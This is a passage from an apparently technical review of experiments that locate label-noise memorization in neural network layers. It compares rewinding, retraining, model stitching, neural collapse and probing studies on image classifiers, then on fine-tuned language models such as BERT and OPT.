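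Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-9, the much deeper ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with the architecture used in language models. They trained the networks for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, usually with 10% of the labels wrong. In the two larger networks, they treated each block of layers as a single unit.

The first test, gradient accounting, measured the length (norm) of the clean and the noisy gradient in each layer and epoch. It divided each norm by the square root of the number of weights in the layer, to make layers of different sizes comparable.

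In every layer, the noisy tenth of the data contributed about as much to the gradient as the clean nine-tenths, so no layer stood out. The average gradient over noisy examples was about nine times as large as the average over clean ones. The pattern held in all three networks and datasets, with 5%, 10% and 20% noise.

The loss function explains part of this. The size of its gradient with respect to the given label's score is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to that label. If the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to a clean image's label and 0.05 to a mislabeled image's label, the gradient is 19 times as large for the mislabeled image. Backpropagation carries this error through all the layers, so an image that the network hasn't yet fitted can strongly affect the updates to every layer, wherever the network eventually stores its label.

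Maini and colleagues also compared the directions of the two gradients, using cosine similarity. This is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, it stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of epochs 10 to 30, the period in which they place the memorization. The two gradients therefore largely canceled. If both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is −0.75, the length of their sum is

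√(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.71

They concluded that learning the noisy examples works against learning the clean ones, at least at the level of whole layers. They could not tell whether the same conflict occurs within each neuron.

Equal and opposite gradients also have a simpler explanation. When training has nearly converged, the total gradient is close to zero in every layer, so the gradients from the clean and noisy examples must have about the same length and point in opposite directions. This would be true even of a network that stored all its wrong labels in one layer. It would also explain why the noisy examples contributed only slightly less than the clean ones when just 1% of the labels were wrong, but not why they contributed far more when 99% were wrong.

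Gradient accounting is therefore good evidence that noisy examples do not act mainly on the late layers during training, but weak evidence about where the trained network stores their labels. Zhang and colleagues had already found that how far a layer's weights moved during training did not clearly predict whether the layer was critical.

### Rewinding, measured on the wrong labels

In the second test, Maini and colleagues rewound one layer at a time. Unlike Stephenson's group, they measured accuracy separately on the clean and the noisy training examples. They counted a prediction on a noisy example as correct if it matched the given label, so accuracy on the noisy examples directly measures memorization.

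The networks learned the wrong labels late. Accuracy on noisy examples stayed below 20% until epoch 30, which seems inconsistent with the statement that memorization happened between epochs 10 and 30, unless the two descriptions refer to different networks. Whichever timing is correct, rewinding the last layers to weights from before memorization should have removed most of the wrong labels if those layers had memorized them, but it had little effect.

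This shows that the network did not need the late changes in those layers, though the layers may still help produce the wrong label. For example, by epoch 20 the last layer has learned which features indicate a dog. If earlier layers then learn to give a mislabeled cat those features, the old version of the last layer will output "dog" for it. The result fits well with Feldman and Zhang's finding that the layers before the last one already separate memorized images by labeled class.

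The critical layers also differed between networks and datasets. In ResNet-50, rewinding the third group of layers did the most damage on CIFAR-10, but rewinding the fourth did more on MNIST. The fourth group is the last before the output layer, so Maini's own results include an exception to the claim that critical layers are generally not the last ones.

Rewinding is also hard to interpret because the layers that mattered for noisy examples tended to matter for clean ones too. If rewinding a layer ruins the network's predictions for both, the layer may have stored the wrong labels, or the network may no longer work. Layers also learn at different speeds. A layer that stopped changing at epoch 15 will look redundant when rewound to epoch 20, because rewinding hardly changes it. Rewinding further can also be less disruptive. Zhang and colleagues found that in some networks, for many layers,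 rewinding to the starting weights did less damage than rewinding to the weights after one epoch.

### Retraining a layer on clean examples

The third test avoids much of this by retraining the layer after resetting it. Maini and colleagues returned one layer to its starting weights and trained it for up to 20 epochs on clean examples only. They froze the weights of all the other layers, where only the running averages that batch normalization uses to rescale activations could change.

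The retrained layer starts from its weights before any training and never sees a mislabeled image, so it holds no information about the wrong labels. If the network still predicts those labels, the information must be in the other layers. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, accuracy on the noisy examples returned to nearly 100%.

Retraining a layer on clean examples can bring back wrong labels because the layer has to work with the frozen layers on either side, which still respond differently to the mislabeled images. As it learns to pass on the features of clean images, the layer can also restore the path that led to the wrong labels.

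A successful retraining shows that the layer was redundant. A failed one doesn't show that the layer was needed, because there may be several ways to fit the clean examples, and only some of them also reproduce the wrong labels. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the frozen layers pass on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Cats have *a* = −1, dogs have *a* = +1, and *b* is 0 for all clean images. One mislabeled cat has *a* = −1 and *b* = 3, because an earlier layer has learned to detect an odd detail in it. The next layer computes

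score = *w*₁ × *a* + *w*₂ × *b*

and the network predicts "dog" if the score is positive. In the original network both weights were 1, so the mislabeled cat got a score of 2 and the network predicted "dog".

Now reset this layer and retrain it on clean images. They teach it that *w*₁ should be 1, but they have no effect on *w*₂, because *b* is always 0. The second weight therefore keeps its random starting value:

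| Starting value of *w*₂ | Score of the mislabeled cat | Prediction | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | "dog" (wrong label) | The layer is redundant |
| −0.2 | −1 − 0.6 = −1.6 | "cat" (true label) | Inconclusive |

The frozen layers hold the same information in both rows. The reset weight's starting value determines whether retraining recovers the wrong label.

When Maini and colleagues retrained layer 5 of a ResNet-9 on clean MNIST examples, the network's accuracy on the mislabeled examples, measured against their wrong labels, rose above 70% and then fell below 10%. A network with no information about the random wrong labels could not have matched 70% of them, so the other layers must have held enough to recover most of them. Further training then changed layer 5 so that the network no longer reproduced those labels. The final accuracy alone would have made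 layer 5 look essential for memorizing them.

Maini and colleagues therefore count a layer as redundant if accuracy on the noisy examples was high at any point during retraining. On their project page, however, they describe layers 4 and 5 as more important for memorization because all the other layers could be retrained to 100%. By their own reasoning, the test can't establish that these two layers are important, although they might be.

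If a network recovers the wrong labels after one layer is rewound and retrained, this shows that the other layers hold enough information to recover them, but the original layer may have held some of that information too.

### Correctly labeled but unusual images

Maini and colleagues repeated the tests on networks trained without label noise, using atypical images in place of mislabeled ones. They selected these images by their consistency score, which estimates how reliably networks predict an image's label when they have not trained on that image. They counted images with a score below 0.5 as memorized.

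The results were similar for atypical images. They contributed about as much gradient as the far more numerous typical images, and rewinding suggested that their memorization was spread over several layers. After any single layer was retrained on typical images only, the network could again classify the atypical ones correctly. Maini and colleagues concluded that memorization of atypical images is even more dispersed than that of mislabeled ones.

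The greater success with atypical images may reflect an easier task as well as a wider spread of memorization. An atypical image's label is correct, so typical images of the same class provide some support for it, while clean images provide none for a random wrong label. A retrained layer could therefore get part of the way to the right answer on an atypical image by learning the class, without any help from what the other layers had memorized.

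### Comparing the two rewinding studies

In 2021, Stephenson and colleagues recovered test accuracy by rewinding late layers. Maini and colleagues also rewound late layers, but found that the wrong labels remained memorized. The two studies differed in many other ways too. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Ketha and Ramaswamy, misreports the 2021 result as a recovery from rewinding early layers.

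| | Stephenson and colleagues (2021) | Maini and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50% of labels shuffled | 10% of labels changed to a wrong class, also 5% and 20% |
| Datasets | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN |
| Networks | VGG16, AlexNet, ResNet18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, small vision transformer |
| Training length | 1,000 epochs for VGG16 | 50 epochs |
| Training method | Adam, small fixed step size | Stochastic gradient descent, step size that rises and then falls |
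| Regularization | No weight decay; dropout in two linear layers of VGG16 | Weight decay and data augmentation not specified |
| Layers rewound | One convolutional layer at a time; in VGG16, never the three final linear layers | One layer at a time, or one block in the larger networks |
| Accuracy measured | Test set, and training set as a whole | Clean and noisy training examples separately |

The last row is probably the most important. Test accuracy can recover while the wrong labels remain, so both results could be true of the same network. In that case, the only conflict would be over how to interpret the measurements as evidence about memorization.

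The 2021 study also shuffled half of the CIFAR-100 labels, which gave its networks nearly 25,000 wrong labels to memorize, about five times as many as in Maini's main CIFAR-10 experiment. Zhang and colleagues found fewer robust layers in networks with less spare capacity, so a network that memorizes 25,000 wrong labels may depend more on each layer. Maini's group tested noise rates only up to 20% in their rewinding experiments.

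Architecture may matter as well. All three of Maini's networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights of many ResNet blocks with new random ones, the network still worked, probably because most of the information bypassed those blocks. If so, rewinding one block is a mild intervention. VGG16 and AlexNet have no skip connections, so everything must pass through the rewound layer. But skip connections can't be the whole explanation, because Stephenson and colleagues also saw test accuracy improve in ResNet18.

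Training methods alone can change which layers are critical. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) compared 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images with different procedures. They replaced the weights of one layer at a time with new random ones and measured how much the output probabilities changed, from 0% (no change) to 100%. For one convolutional layer in the third group, the change averaged 36% across all networks but was 95% in a network trained with PixMix, a form of data augmentation.

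Modern training recipes, which combine many adjustments and often run for longer, made the early layers more critical and the deep layers less so. Training on images altered to fool the network also made early layers more critical, and it raised average criticality across all layers. Only the first convolution, the output layer and a few layers at the start of the groups were critical in nearly every case. Gavrikov and colleagues did not study wrong labels, but their result makes it risky to infer a general location for memorization from one training procedure. The 2021 and 2023 studies used different optimizers, batch sizes and training lengths. On datasets of 50,000 images, the 2021 study trained for 1,000 epochs, or about 49,000 steps, and the 2023 study trained for 50 epochs, or about 4,900 steps.

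Neither group reported rewinding each layer of one network and measuring both test accuracy and accuracy on the wrong labels, which would be the direct way to settle the matter. In 2026, Gupta and Saha measured memorization and generalization on the same networks, but they swapped in layers from a network trained on correct labels instead of rewinding.

Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) ran a related test in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*. They wanted to make a trained ResNet-18 forget selected CIFAR-10 images by changing only some of its weights. They used the late-layer claim and Maini's scattered-channel claim as competing ways to choose which weights to reset, and included the earliest layers as a control. Resetting whole layers, chosen without looking at the images to be forgotten, achieved either good forgetting or good test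 accuracy, but never both.

That is some evidence that one of the two outcomes can occur without the other in practice. It doesn't resolve the dispute about wrong labels, because the images to be forgotten were chosen at random from two classes and their labels had not been deliberately corrupted. A network can often classify such images correctly without having memorized them. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues therefore judged forgetting by how closely the network matched one trained without those images, which is a different standard from whether it stops predicting a wrong label.

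### When layers cover for each other

As in the three-layer illustration, layers that are essential together can each look redundant when an experimenter resets them one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues showed this for ordinary classification in a network with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST. Resetting any single layer after the first to its starting weights did little harm, but resetting all of them at once did serious damage. Resetting every other layer did much less damage, so about half of the layers could be reset together if they were the right ones. Deep ResNets behaved similarly.

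They also found that a trained network can depend on a group of layers that it could have been trained to do without. When they kept most of the blocks in a 152-layer ResNet at their random starting weights throughout training on CIFAR-10, the test error rose only from 8.54% to 9.17%. Resetting the same blocks together after normal training did far more damage, because the other layers had come to depend on them during training, even though the architecture didn't require it. Which layers a network needs therefore depends on how a particular training run distributed the computation across layers, and a run with a different procedure may distribute it differently.

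The outcome of a single-layer test also depends on how firmly the network predicts the wrong label. Suppose that four layers contribute equally to the margin of a wrong label over the true one, which starts at −3, and that their contributions simply add up:

| Contribution of each layer | Final margin | Margin after resetting one layer | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 | Every layer is critical |
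| 2 | +5 | +3 | Every layer is redundant |

The four layers contribute equally to the wrong label in both cases, but the strength of their contributions differs between the two, and this reverses the result. Further training can increase the margins, so a layer that looks critical soon after memorization could look redundant later, even if the memorization is still distributed the same way. Studies that compare networks should therefore report the margins on noisy examples as well as the accuracy, which stays at 100% while the margins keep growing.

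Maini and colleagues' results rule out the possibility that a single late layer alone holds all the wrong labels. They are consistent with memorization spread evenly over all layers, but also with memorization concentrated in the last three, if any two of those can make up for the loss of the third. Telling these apart requires rewinding layers in groups. ResNet-9 has nine layers with weights, which makes 36 pairs and 502 groups of two or more, few enough to test them all. A network with 50 layers already has 1,225 pairs, and far too many larger groups to test. Later experiments on language models replaced several neighboring layers at once, while Maini and colleagues went on to look for the individual neurons behind each wrong label.

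## Later image experiments on stitching, architecture and augmentation

Rewinding one layer at a time can miss memorization that several layers share. In 2026, Gupta, Saha and Rai addressed this by joining sections of two networks, a noisy one trained on partly wrong labels and a clean one trained on correct labels. Other groups compared architectures and training methods, which had both differed between the 2021 and 2023 rewinding studies. Their results suggest that early and late layers both contribute to memorization, and that the training method can change where in the network the wrong labels become readable.

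### Joining two networks

Model stitching connects the early layers of one trained network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver. Two separately trained networks rarely use the same channel for the same feature, so the experimenter puts a small translation layer, the stitch, between them. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, describe a common procedure:

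1. Cut two networks of the same architecture at the same point, and freeze the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
2. Insert a 1×1 convolution as the stitch. At each position in the image, it computes weighted sums of the sender's channels, so it can mix channels but not combine neighboring positions.
3. Train only the stitch, then measure the joined network's accuracy on test images.

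If the joined network is at least as accurate as the receiver was on its own, the two networks count as compatible at that layer.

Gupta and colleagues used stitching to compare networks trained on noisy and clean labels, layer by layer. They tested a custom convolutional network, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at several noise rates. The 2024 workshop version, *Understanding Memorization using Representation Similarity Analysis and Model Stitching*, also used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers represent the same images.

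### Clean early layers and noisy deep layers

Giving the noisy network clean early layers greatly reduced memorization and improved generalization. If the layers were clean up to a certain depth, the network generalized about as well as one trained without noise. A network with noisy early layers and clean deep ones could not memorize all the wrong labels.

| Early layers | Deep layers | Memorization of wrong labels | Generalization |
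|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Noisy | High | Reduced |
| Clean | Noisy | Much lower | Better, and close to the clean network's if enough layers are clean |
| Noisy | Clean | Incomplete | Not the point of this comparison |
| Clean | Clean | None beyond chance | Best |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that deep layers play the dominant role in memorization, while early layers matter as much as deep ones for generalization. Clean early layers are nearly enough for good generalization, but noisy early layers are not enough for full memorization. Deep layers are not enough either, since they lose most of the wrong labels when the early layers are clean. The results are consistent with memorization needing both early and deep layers.

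The mislabeled cat from the retraining example shows how this can happen. An early layer detects an odd detail and outputs *b* = 3, and a deep layer adds this to the class feature *a* = −1, so the score is 2 and the network predicts "dog". Replacing the early layers with clean ones that don't detect the detail sets *b* to 0 and lowers the score to −1. Replacing the deep layers with clean ones that don't use *b* also lowers the score to −1. Either replacement restores the prediction "cat", because the wrong label requires both an early layer that detects the detail and a deep layer that uses it.

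Replacing the early layers could reduce memorization even if the original early layers had learned nothing special about the mislabeled images. The noisy deep layers have adapted to the features that the noisy early layers produce, and clean early layers may represent the same details differently. A stitch trained on clean images would learn to translate the class features, but nothing in that training would push it to translate details that identify one mislabeled photograph.

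Clean layers can retain such details. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy used corrupted labels to build probes on the layers of networks trained on correct labels. Some probes reproduced a large share of the corrupted labels. A useful control for the stitching experiment would be to take the early layers from a network trained on a different set of random wrong labels. If memorization fell as far as it does with clean early layers, the mismatch between the two networks would be enough to explain the fall.

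Joining early layers trained on noisy labels to deep layers trained on clean ones gives a result that is easier to interpret when some memorization survives. The deep layers were never trained on the wrong labels, so if the joined network predicts those labels more often than chance, the memorization must come from the early layers or the stitch. A stitch between two 512-channel layers has 262,144 weights, compared with 4,096 between two 64-channel layers. A wide stitch trained on noisy labels could memorize some of them itself, so the interpretation depends on which labels were used to train the stitch.

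### When stitching succeeds too easily

Smith and colleagues showed that two networks can be compatible without using the same information. They trained a receiver to recognize grayscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy. The sender had learned only to distinguish plain patches of color. They then trained the stitch on color patches, with one color for each digit, and the joined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy. Replacing the sender's representations with ten clusters of random noise, one for each class, also gave full compatibility with a digit classifier.

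The stitch only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver outputs the right digit. Compatibility therefore shows that the sender separates the classes, but not how. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' finding that cleaning the early layers makes the deeper layers functionally more similar to those of the clean network. The objection applies less to their results on memorization, because randomly mislabeled images don't form a natural cluster that a stitch could move to the wrong class.

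A stitch may also fail because training did not find a good translation, so noisy early layers might hold more information about the wrong labels than a joined network can use. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that stitches trained for accuracy can give the receiver inputs very unlike those it normally gets, and can make a layer look less similar to itself than to other layers. It recommends training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own representations instead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026) proposes a stricter test that also considers which changes to an input leave each network's representations unchanged.

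### Grouping by true and given labels

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Are all layers created equal: A neural collapse perspective*, compared how different architectures group mislabeled images. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when a network keeps training after it has fitted its training set. In the last layer before the output, the representations of each class's images converge toward a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Zhou and colleagues measured how far each layer had progressed toward this pattern.

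Their measure of within-class compression compares the spread of each class with the distance between classes. For two classes it is

compression measure = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the class centers)

where the variance is the average squared distance of an image from its class center. They add up the values for all pairs of classes. A lower value means tighter and better separated classes. For each layer of a network trained on noisy labels, they then compute

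memorization ratio = measure on the correctly labeled data / measure on the noisy data

A ratio above 1 means the layer groups images better by the noisy labels than by the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues call such layers memorization layers.

For a small example, suppose that 20% of cats carry the label "dog" and 20% of dogs carry the label "cat". A layer places correctly labeled cats around −1 and correctly labeled dogs around +1, with a variance of 0.2 around each position. The ratio then depends on where the layer places the mislabeled images:

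| Position of the mislabeled cats (mislabeled dogs mirror it) | Measure by true label | Measure by given label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, with the other cats | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 0, halfway | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |
| +1, with the dogs | 0.58 | 0.05 | 12 |

Zhou and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers and three sizes of Swin transformer on CIFAR-10 with randomly changed labels. Swin is a vision transformer that mostly compares image patches within small windows. The ratio rose from layer to layer in the ResNets and exceeded 1 in the last layers, but it stayed below 1 in every layer of the Swin transformers. At a given noise rate, the ratio was higher in deeper ResNets but lower in deeper Swin transformers.

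Linear probes on correctly labeled test images showed a similar pattern. The noise rate hardly affected their accuracy in early layers but affected it more in deeper ones.

The experiments also included CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. Three sets of these labels, with error rates of 9.03%, 17.23% and 40.21%, produced the same trends as random noise, including the late rise in ResNets. But the ratio can't distinguish memorizing individual images from learning a rule that reproduces the annotators' common confusions.

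Like the probes, the ratio does not show which layers cause the wrong predictions, and a network can predict wrong labels even when the ratio is low. Suppose the last layer before the output leaves the mislabeled cats at −1 on the first axis but puts them at 0.5 on a second axis, where mislabeled dogs are at −0.5 and correctly labeled images are at 0. The ratio is then only about 0.10. But if the output layer adds four times the second number to the first, the mislabeled cats score −1 + 4 × 0.5 = +1 on average, and the network labels most of them "dog".

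Ratios below 1 in the Swin transformers could mean that they memorized fewer wrong labels, or that they memorized them without regrouping the images. Zhou and colleagues did not report how many wrong labels each network had fitted, which would help distinguish these explanations. They attribute the difference to architecture, but they also trained the ResNets with stochastic gradient descent and the Swin transformers with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. The effect of depth also depends on the type of noise. When they corrupted the images instead of the labels, deeper Swin transformers had higher ratios, while depth made little difference in ResNets.

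Their results for correct labels may help explain why so many layers look redundant in rewinding tests. In ResNets with 50 or more layers, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the middle layers barely improved the grouping. Increasing the depth from 50 to 152 layers raised CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 95.55% to 95.58%. If a layer contributes little to the grouping of any images, rewinding it may have little effect on clean or noisy examples.

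### Random labels with data augmentation

*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that the training method affects where in the network wrong labels become readable. The researchers replaced every training label with a random one. They divided the network into an encoder, such as ResNet18 without its output layer, and a projector with one hidden layer of 65,536 neurons. The encoder's output is called the embedding.

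They trained this network with and without data augmentation. For the augmented version, they randomly changed each image's crop, orientation and color at every step but kept its random label the same. They also used mixup, which blends two images and their labels. Both versions eventually fitted the random labels of the unaltered training images perfectly.

They then used nearest-neighbor probes with 20 neighbors to check what each layer had learned. To measure useful features, they labeled the training images correctly and classified test images. Without augmentation, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 gave these accuracies, where guessing would give 10%:

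| Point in the network | Before training | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 36.9% | 34.3% |
| Stage 2 | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| Stage 3 | 36.5% | 30.4% |
| Stage 4 | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Embedding | 40.2% | 12.4% |
| Projector's hidden layer | 38.4% | 10.5% |
| Output | 24.2% | 10.5% |

Even an untrained network preserves some similarities between images, which explains the accuracies before training. Memorizing the random labels destroyed most of these similarities from the fourth stage onward, but few of them in the first two stages.

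With augmentation, accuracy at the embedding rose to 76.2%, compared with 91.3% for a network trained on correct labels, also with augmentation. The encoder had learned to group images by their true class even though it had trained only on random labels. A second set of probes, built from the random labels, did no better than guessing at layers before the projector. In the projector, they recovered the random labels, while accuracy for the true classes collapsed. Anagnostidis and colleagues call this benign memorization. They also found high accuracy at the embedding with VGG11 (71.9% on CIFAR-10), and smaller but clear gains on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

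Their explanation is that augmentation gives the network too many images to memorize separately. To test this, they made a fixed number of altered copies of each image and gave every copy its own random label. As the number of copies grew, ResNet18 could no longer fit the labels within 5,000 epochs. When all copies of an image share a label, it is easier for the encoder to learn nearly the same representation for all of them, so that the projector has to memorize only one label per image. Ignoring changes in crop and color also happens to bring images of the same class together.

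Another experiment ruled out the explanation that augmentation helps because it preserves each image's true class. Instead of altered copies, each of 1,000 images had 50 different photographs of the same class, all with the same random label. Accuracy at the embedding was 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 images. Altered copies of an image resemble each other closely enough for the encoder to learn what they have in common, but separate photographs of cats, for example, do not.

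These results come from unusual training conditions. With augmentation, the network made no visible progress for about 3,000 epochs, then began to improve rapidly, and the run lasted about 13,000 epochs. The projector also had an unusually large capacity for memorization. If the embedding has ResNet18's usual 512 numbers, the projector has about 34 million weights, roughly three times as many as the encoder. Anagnostidis and colleagues found that wider projectors generally improved the embedding and that very narrow ones made training extremely difficult.

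The width of the projector may explain why Feldman and Zhang's last-layer experiment turned out so differently. They retrained only an ordinary output layer, which was too limited to memorize many examples by itself, whereas a projector with a wide hidden layer can memorize many more. However, Anagnostidis and colleagues did not replace or reset any layers, so their probes can't rule out small signals from the encoder that help the projector distinguish individual images.

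### Information about the labels during training

The experiments above mostly describe trained networks. Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2023), in *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, followed the layers during training. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. It is difficult to estimate for a layer with hundreds of activations, so they used a simpler version called sliced mutual information. This method projects the representations onto a random line, which reduces each image to one number, and measures how much that number reveals about the label. The result is averaged over many random lines, about 1,000 in their experiments.

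Wongso and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, with noise rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. In the MNIST network with noisy labels, sliced information about the given labels first rose in every hidden layer and then fell. It fell further in deep layers and settled sooner in early layers. They concluded that all layers begin to memorize, but that deep layers keep memorizing until the network has fitted the whole training set.

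Information about the given labels falls while the network is memorizing them, possibly because it is averaged over random lines. This average favors labels that are separated along many directions. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random line typically captures only about 4% of a separation along any one direction (1/√512 ≈ 0.04). Early in training, broad class groups can show up on many lines. Memorization may break up these groups and separate the mislabeled images along a few specific directions, which most random lines miss.

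This makes the measure an indirect sign of memorization. In the Fashion-MNIST network, the measure eventually fell in all hidden layers even when every label was correct, which Wongso and colleagues attributed to overfitting. A fall therefore doesn't show that a layer is learning wrong labels. *Curse of Slicing* (2025) argues more broadly that sliced mutual information is a deceptive measure of statistical dependence. The finding that early layers settle sooner is useful for understanding when layers change, but it is weak evidence that all of them memorize.

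### Findings that agree and findings that depend on training

In convolutional networks, the compression measure and the nearest-neighbor probes both show that images regroup by their given labels in the later layers, as Stephenson and colleagues found in 2021. Early layers keep more of the true class structure. This is the best-supported finding, although both methods measure how images are arranged and may miss small signals.

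The stitching results are compatible with this account, because an early layer can single out a mislabeled image well before a probe detects the wrong label. They also fit the 2023 finding that rewinding the last layers leaves most wrong labels memorized, if the older versions of those layers still respond to what the early layers detect. Dankers and Titov tested for a similar split between early and late layers in language models by swapping layers between networks.

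The exact depth of the regrouping depends more on the training method. Without augmentation, random labels disrupted ResNet18's fourth stage, but with strong augmentation they affected only the projector. Mild augmentation is apparently not enough to produce this shift. Zhou and colleagues used random crops and flips, and their ResNets still had ratios above 1 in the last layers. Their crops and flips allow 162 versions of each image (81 positions, each flipped or not). Random color changes and mixup allow practically unlimited versions, so the capacity explanation predicts a stronger effect from them. But the two studies also differed in the share of random labels, the length of training and the size of the final layers, any of which could have contributed.

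The difference between ResNets and Swin transformers is less certain, because the optimizer changed along with the architecture. Training both with the same optimizer until they fit the same share of wrong labels would show whether Swin transformers memorize in a different place or only seemed to because they had memorized less.

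## Language models fine-tuned on wrong labels

In 2024, Dankers and Titov extended the search for memorized labels from images to text. They replaced from one to all 12 layers at a time, which can reveal memorization spread across several layers. They also tested the localization methods on networks in which they had forced memorization into known layers.

They studied pretrained transformers, language models that have already learned to predict words from a large body of text. Fine-tuning trains these models further on a smaller labeled dataset, starting from useful features instead of random weights. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each word's representation separately. Both parts add their output to the word's representation, so each layer adjusts what earlier layers computed.

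### Twelve tasks and four methods

Dankers and Titov fine-tuned four 12-layer models (BERT-base, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m) on 12 classification tasks. Five tasks test general language understanding, such as RTE, in which the model decides whether one text follows from another. The other seven cover sentiment (such as SST-2, which sorts movie reviews into positive and negative), hate speech and topics (such as TREC, which sorts questions by subject). Each dataset has between 2,500 and 16,000 training texts.

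The researchers changed 15% of the labels to a random wrong class and trained for 50 epochs. With two classes, this flips the label, so a network that ignored the noise and classified 60% of texts correctly would match about 40% of the wrong labels by chance, far more than in the image experiments. For each network trained on the noisy labels, they also trained one with the same random seed and texts but the original labels.

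They then used four methods to find the layers that memorize:

| Method | Procedure | Sign that a layer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer retraining | Reset layers to their pretrained weights and train them on clean examples for five epochs, with the others frozen | The network no longer predicts the wrong labels |
| Layer swapping | Replace layers with those of the clean twin | The network no longer predicts the wrong labels |
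| Forgetting gradients | Compute how the weights would have to change to raise the loss on noisy examples | The layer's gradients are large |
| Probing | Train a small classifier to tell noisy examples from clean ones by their representations | The classifier does better than at the previous layer |

Dankers and Titov measured the results of retraining and swapping by the memorization error, the share of noisy examples for which the network no longer predicts the given label. They rescaled this error so that replacing all 12 layers gives 1.

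Swapping layers did not require the translation layer used in model stitching. The mixed networks misclassified only 0.3% of clean examples on average, probably because both twins had started from the same pretrained weights. But the clean twin was trained on the same texts with their true labels, so a swapped-in layer can add a memory of the true label as well as remove the memory of the wrong one. Retraining avoids this because the retrained layers never see the noisy texts.

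### A control test with known layers

To check the localization methods, Dankers and Titov trained each network on two tasks at once. Training on RTE could change every layer. Training on the other task, which had the noisy labels, could change only one pair of layers (1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12), so the network had to memorize the wrong labels in that pair. Without RTE, a method could have found the right layers by detecting which ones had changed since pretraining.

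Eleven tasks could serve as the noisy one. The study used two of them to tune the gradient method and tested all four methods on the other nine, which gives 27 tests for each model (nine tasks in three positions). Each method ranked the layers, and its top choice counted as correct if it was one of the two layers that had been allowed to memorize. A random guess would be correct in 2 of 12 cases, or about 17%.

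Swapping and retraining almost always identified a correct layer first. Gradients and probes did so just over 60% of the time. For Pythia, gradients were barely better than guessing.

The gradient method needed corrections to do even this well. In BERT, the raw gradients overstated the importance of later layers. Dankers and Titov therefore subtracted the gradients of clean examples and divided by those of a model that had not been fine-tuned. On the two tuning tasks, this raised accuracy from 58% to 75% for BERT and GPT-Neo, but left OPT at 58% and Pythia at 8%. As with Maini and colleagues' gradient accounting, the size of a layer's gradients is weak evidence of where memorization happens.

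Swapping and retraining may not find the right layers after ordinary training, even though they did so almost perfectly in the control test. Dankers and Titov point out that the test suits these methods unusually well, because it confines memorization to whole layers and the methods replace whole layers. Also, only two layers in the control networks learned from the noisy examples, so the other ten could not serve as a backup.

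Suppose again that the margin of the wrong label starts at −3 and that the layers' contributions add up. In a control network, layers 6 and 7 might each add 2.5 and the other layers nothing, for a final margin of +2. Removing layer 6 or layer 7 lowers the margin to −0.5, so the network no longer predicts the wrong label. In an ordinary network, each of the 12 layers might add 0.5, for a final margin of +3. Removing any one layer leaves a margin of +2.5, so the network still predicts the wrong label and every layer looks redundant.

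### Replacing several layers at once

After ordinary fine-tuning, replacing one layer had little effect. For most combinations of model and task, replacing even the most important layer gave a memorization error below 15%.

Most of the wrong labels in OPT survive the loss of any one layer. If each label depended on a single layer, even a different one for each text, the 12 single-layer errors would add up to at least 1. They add up to only about 0.2 for both RTE and SST-2, based on figures rounded to one decimal.

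Undoing the memorization completely took 7 to 10 layers in these two cases. The results for swapping blocks at either end of OPT also show that the early layers mattered more:

| Layers swapped | RTE, from the first layer up | RTE, from the last layer down | SST-2, from the first layer up | SST-2, from the last layer down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
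| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Retraining gave lower errors than swapping. On RTE, the error was 0.5 after retraining the first six layers and 0.0 after retraining the last six. This is consistent with the clean twin's layers bringing in the true labels, although retraining can also restore the path to the wrong labels.

One experiment kept a single layer of the noisy network and retrained the other 11 only on clean examples. Keeping layer 12 gave an error of 1.0 on both tasks, so it preserved none of the wrong labels. Keeping layer 1 gave an error of 0.6 on RTE and 0.8 on SST-2, so the first layer alone evidently held enough information to recover some of them.

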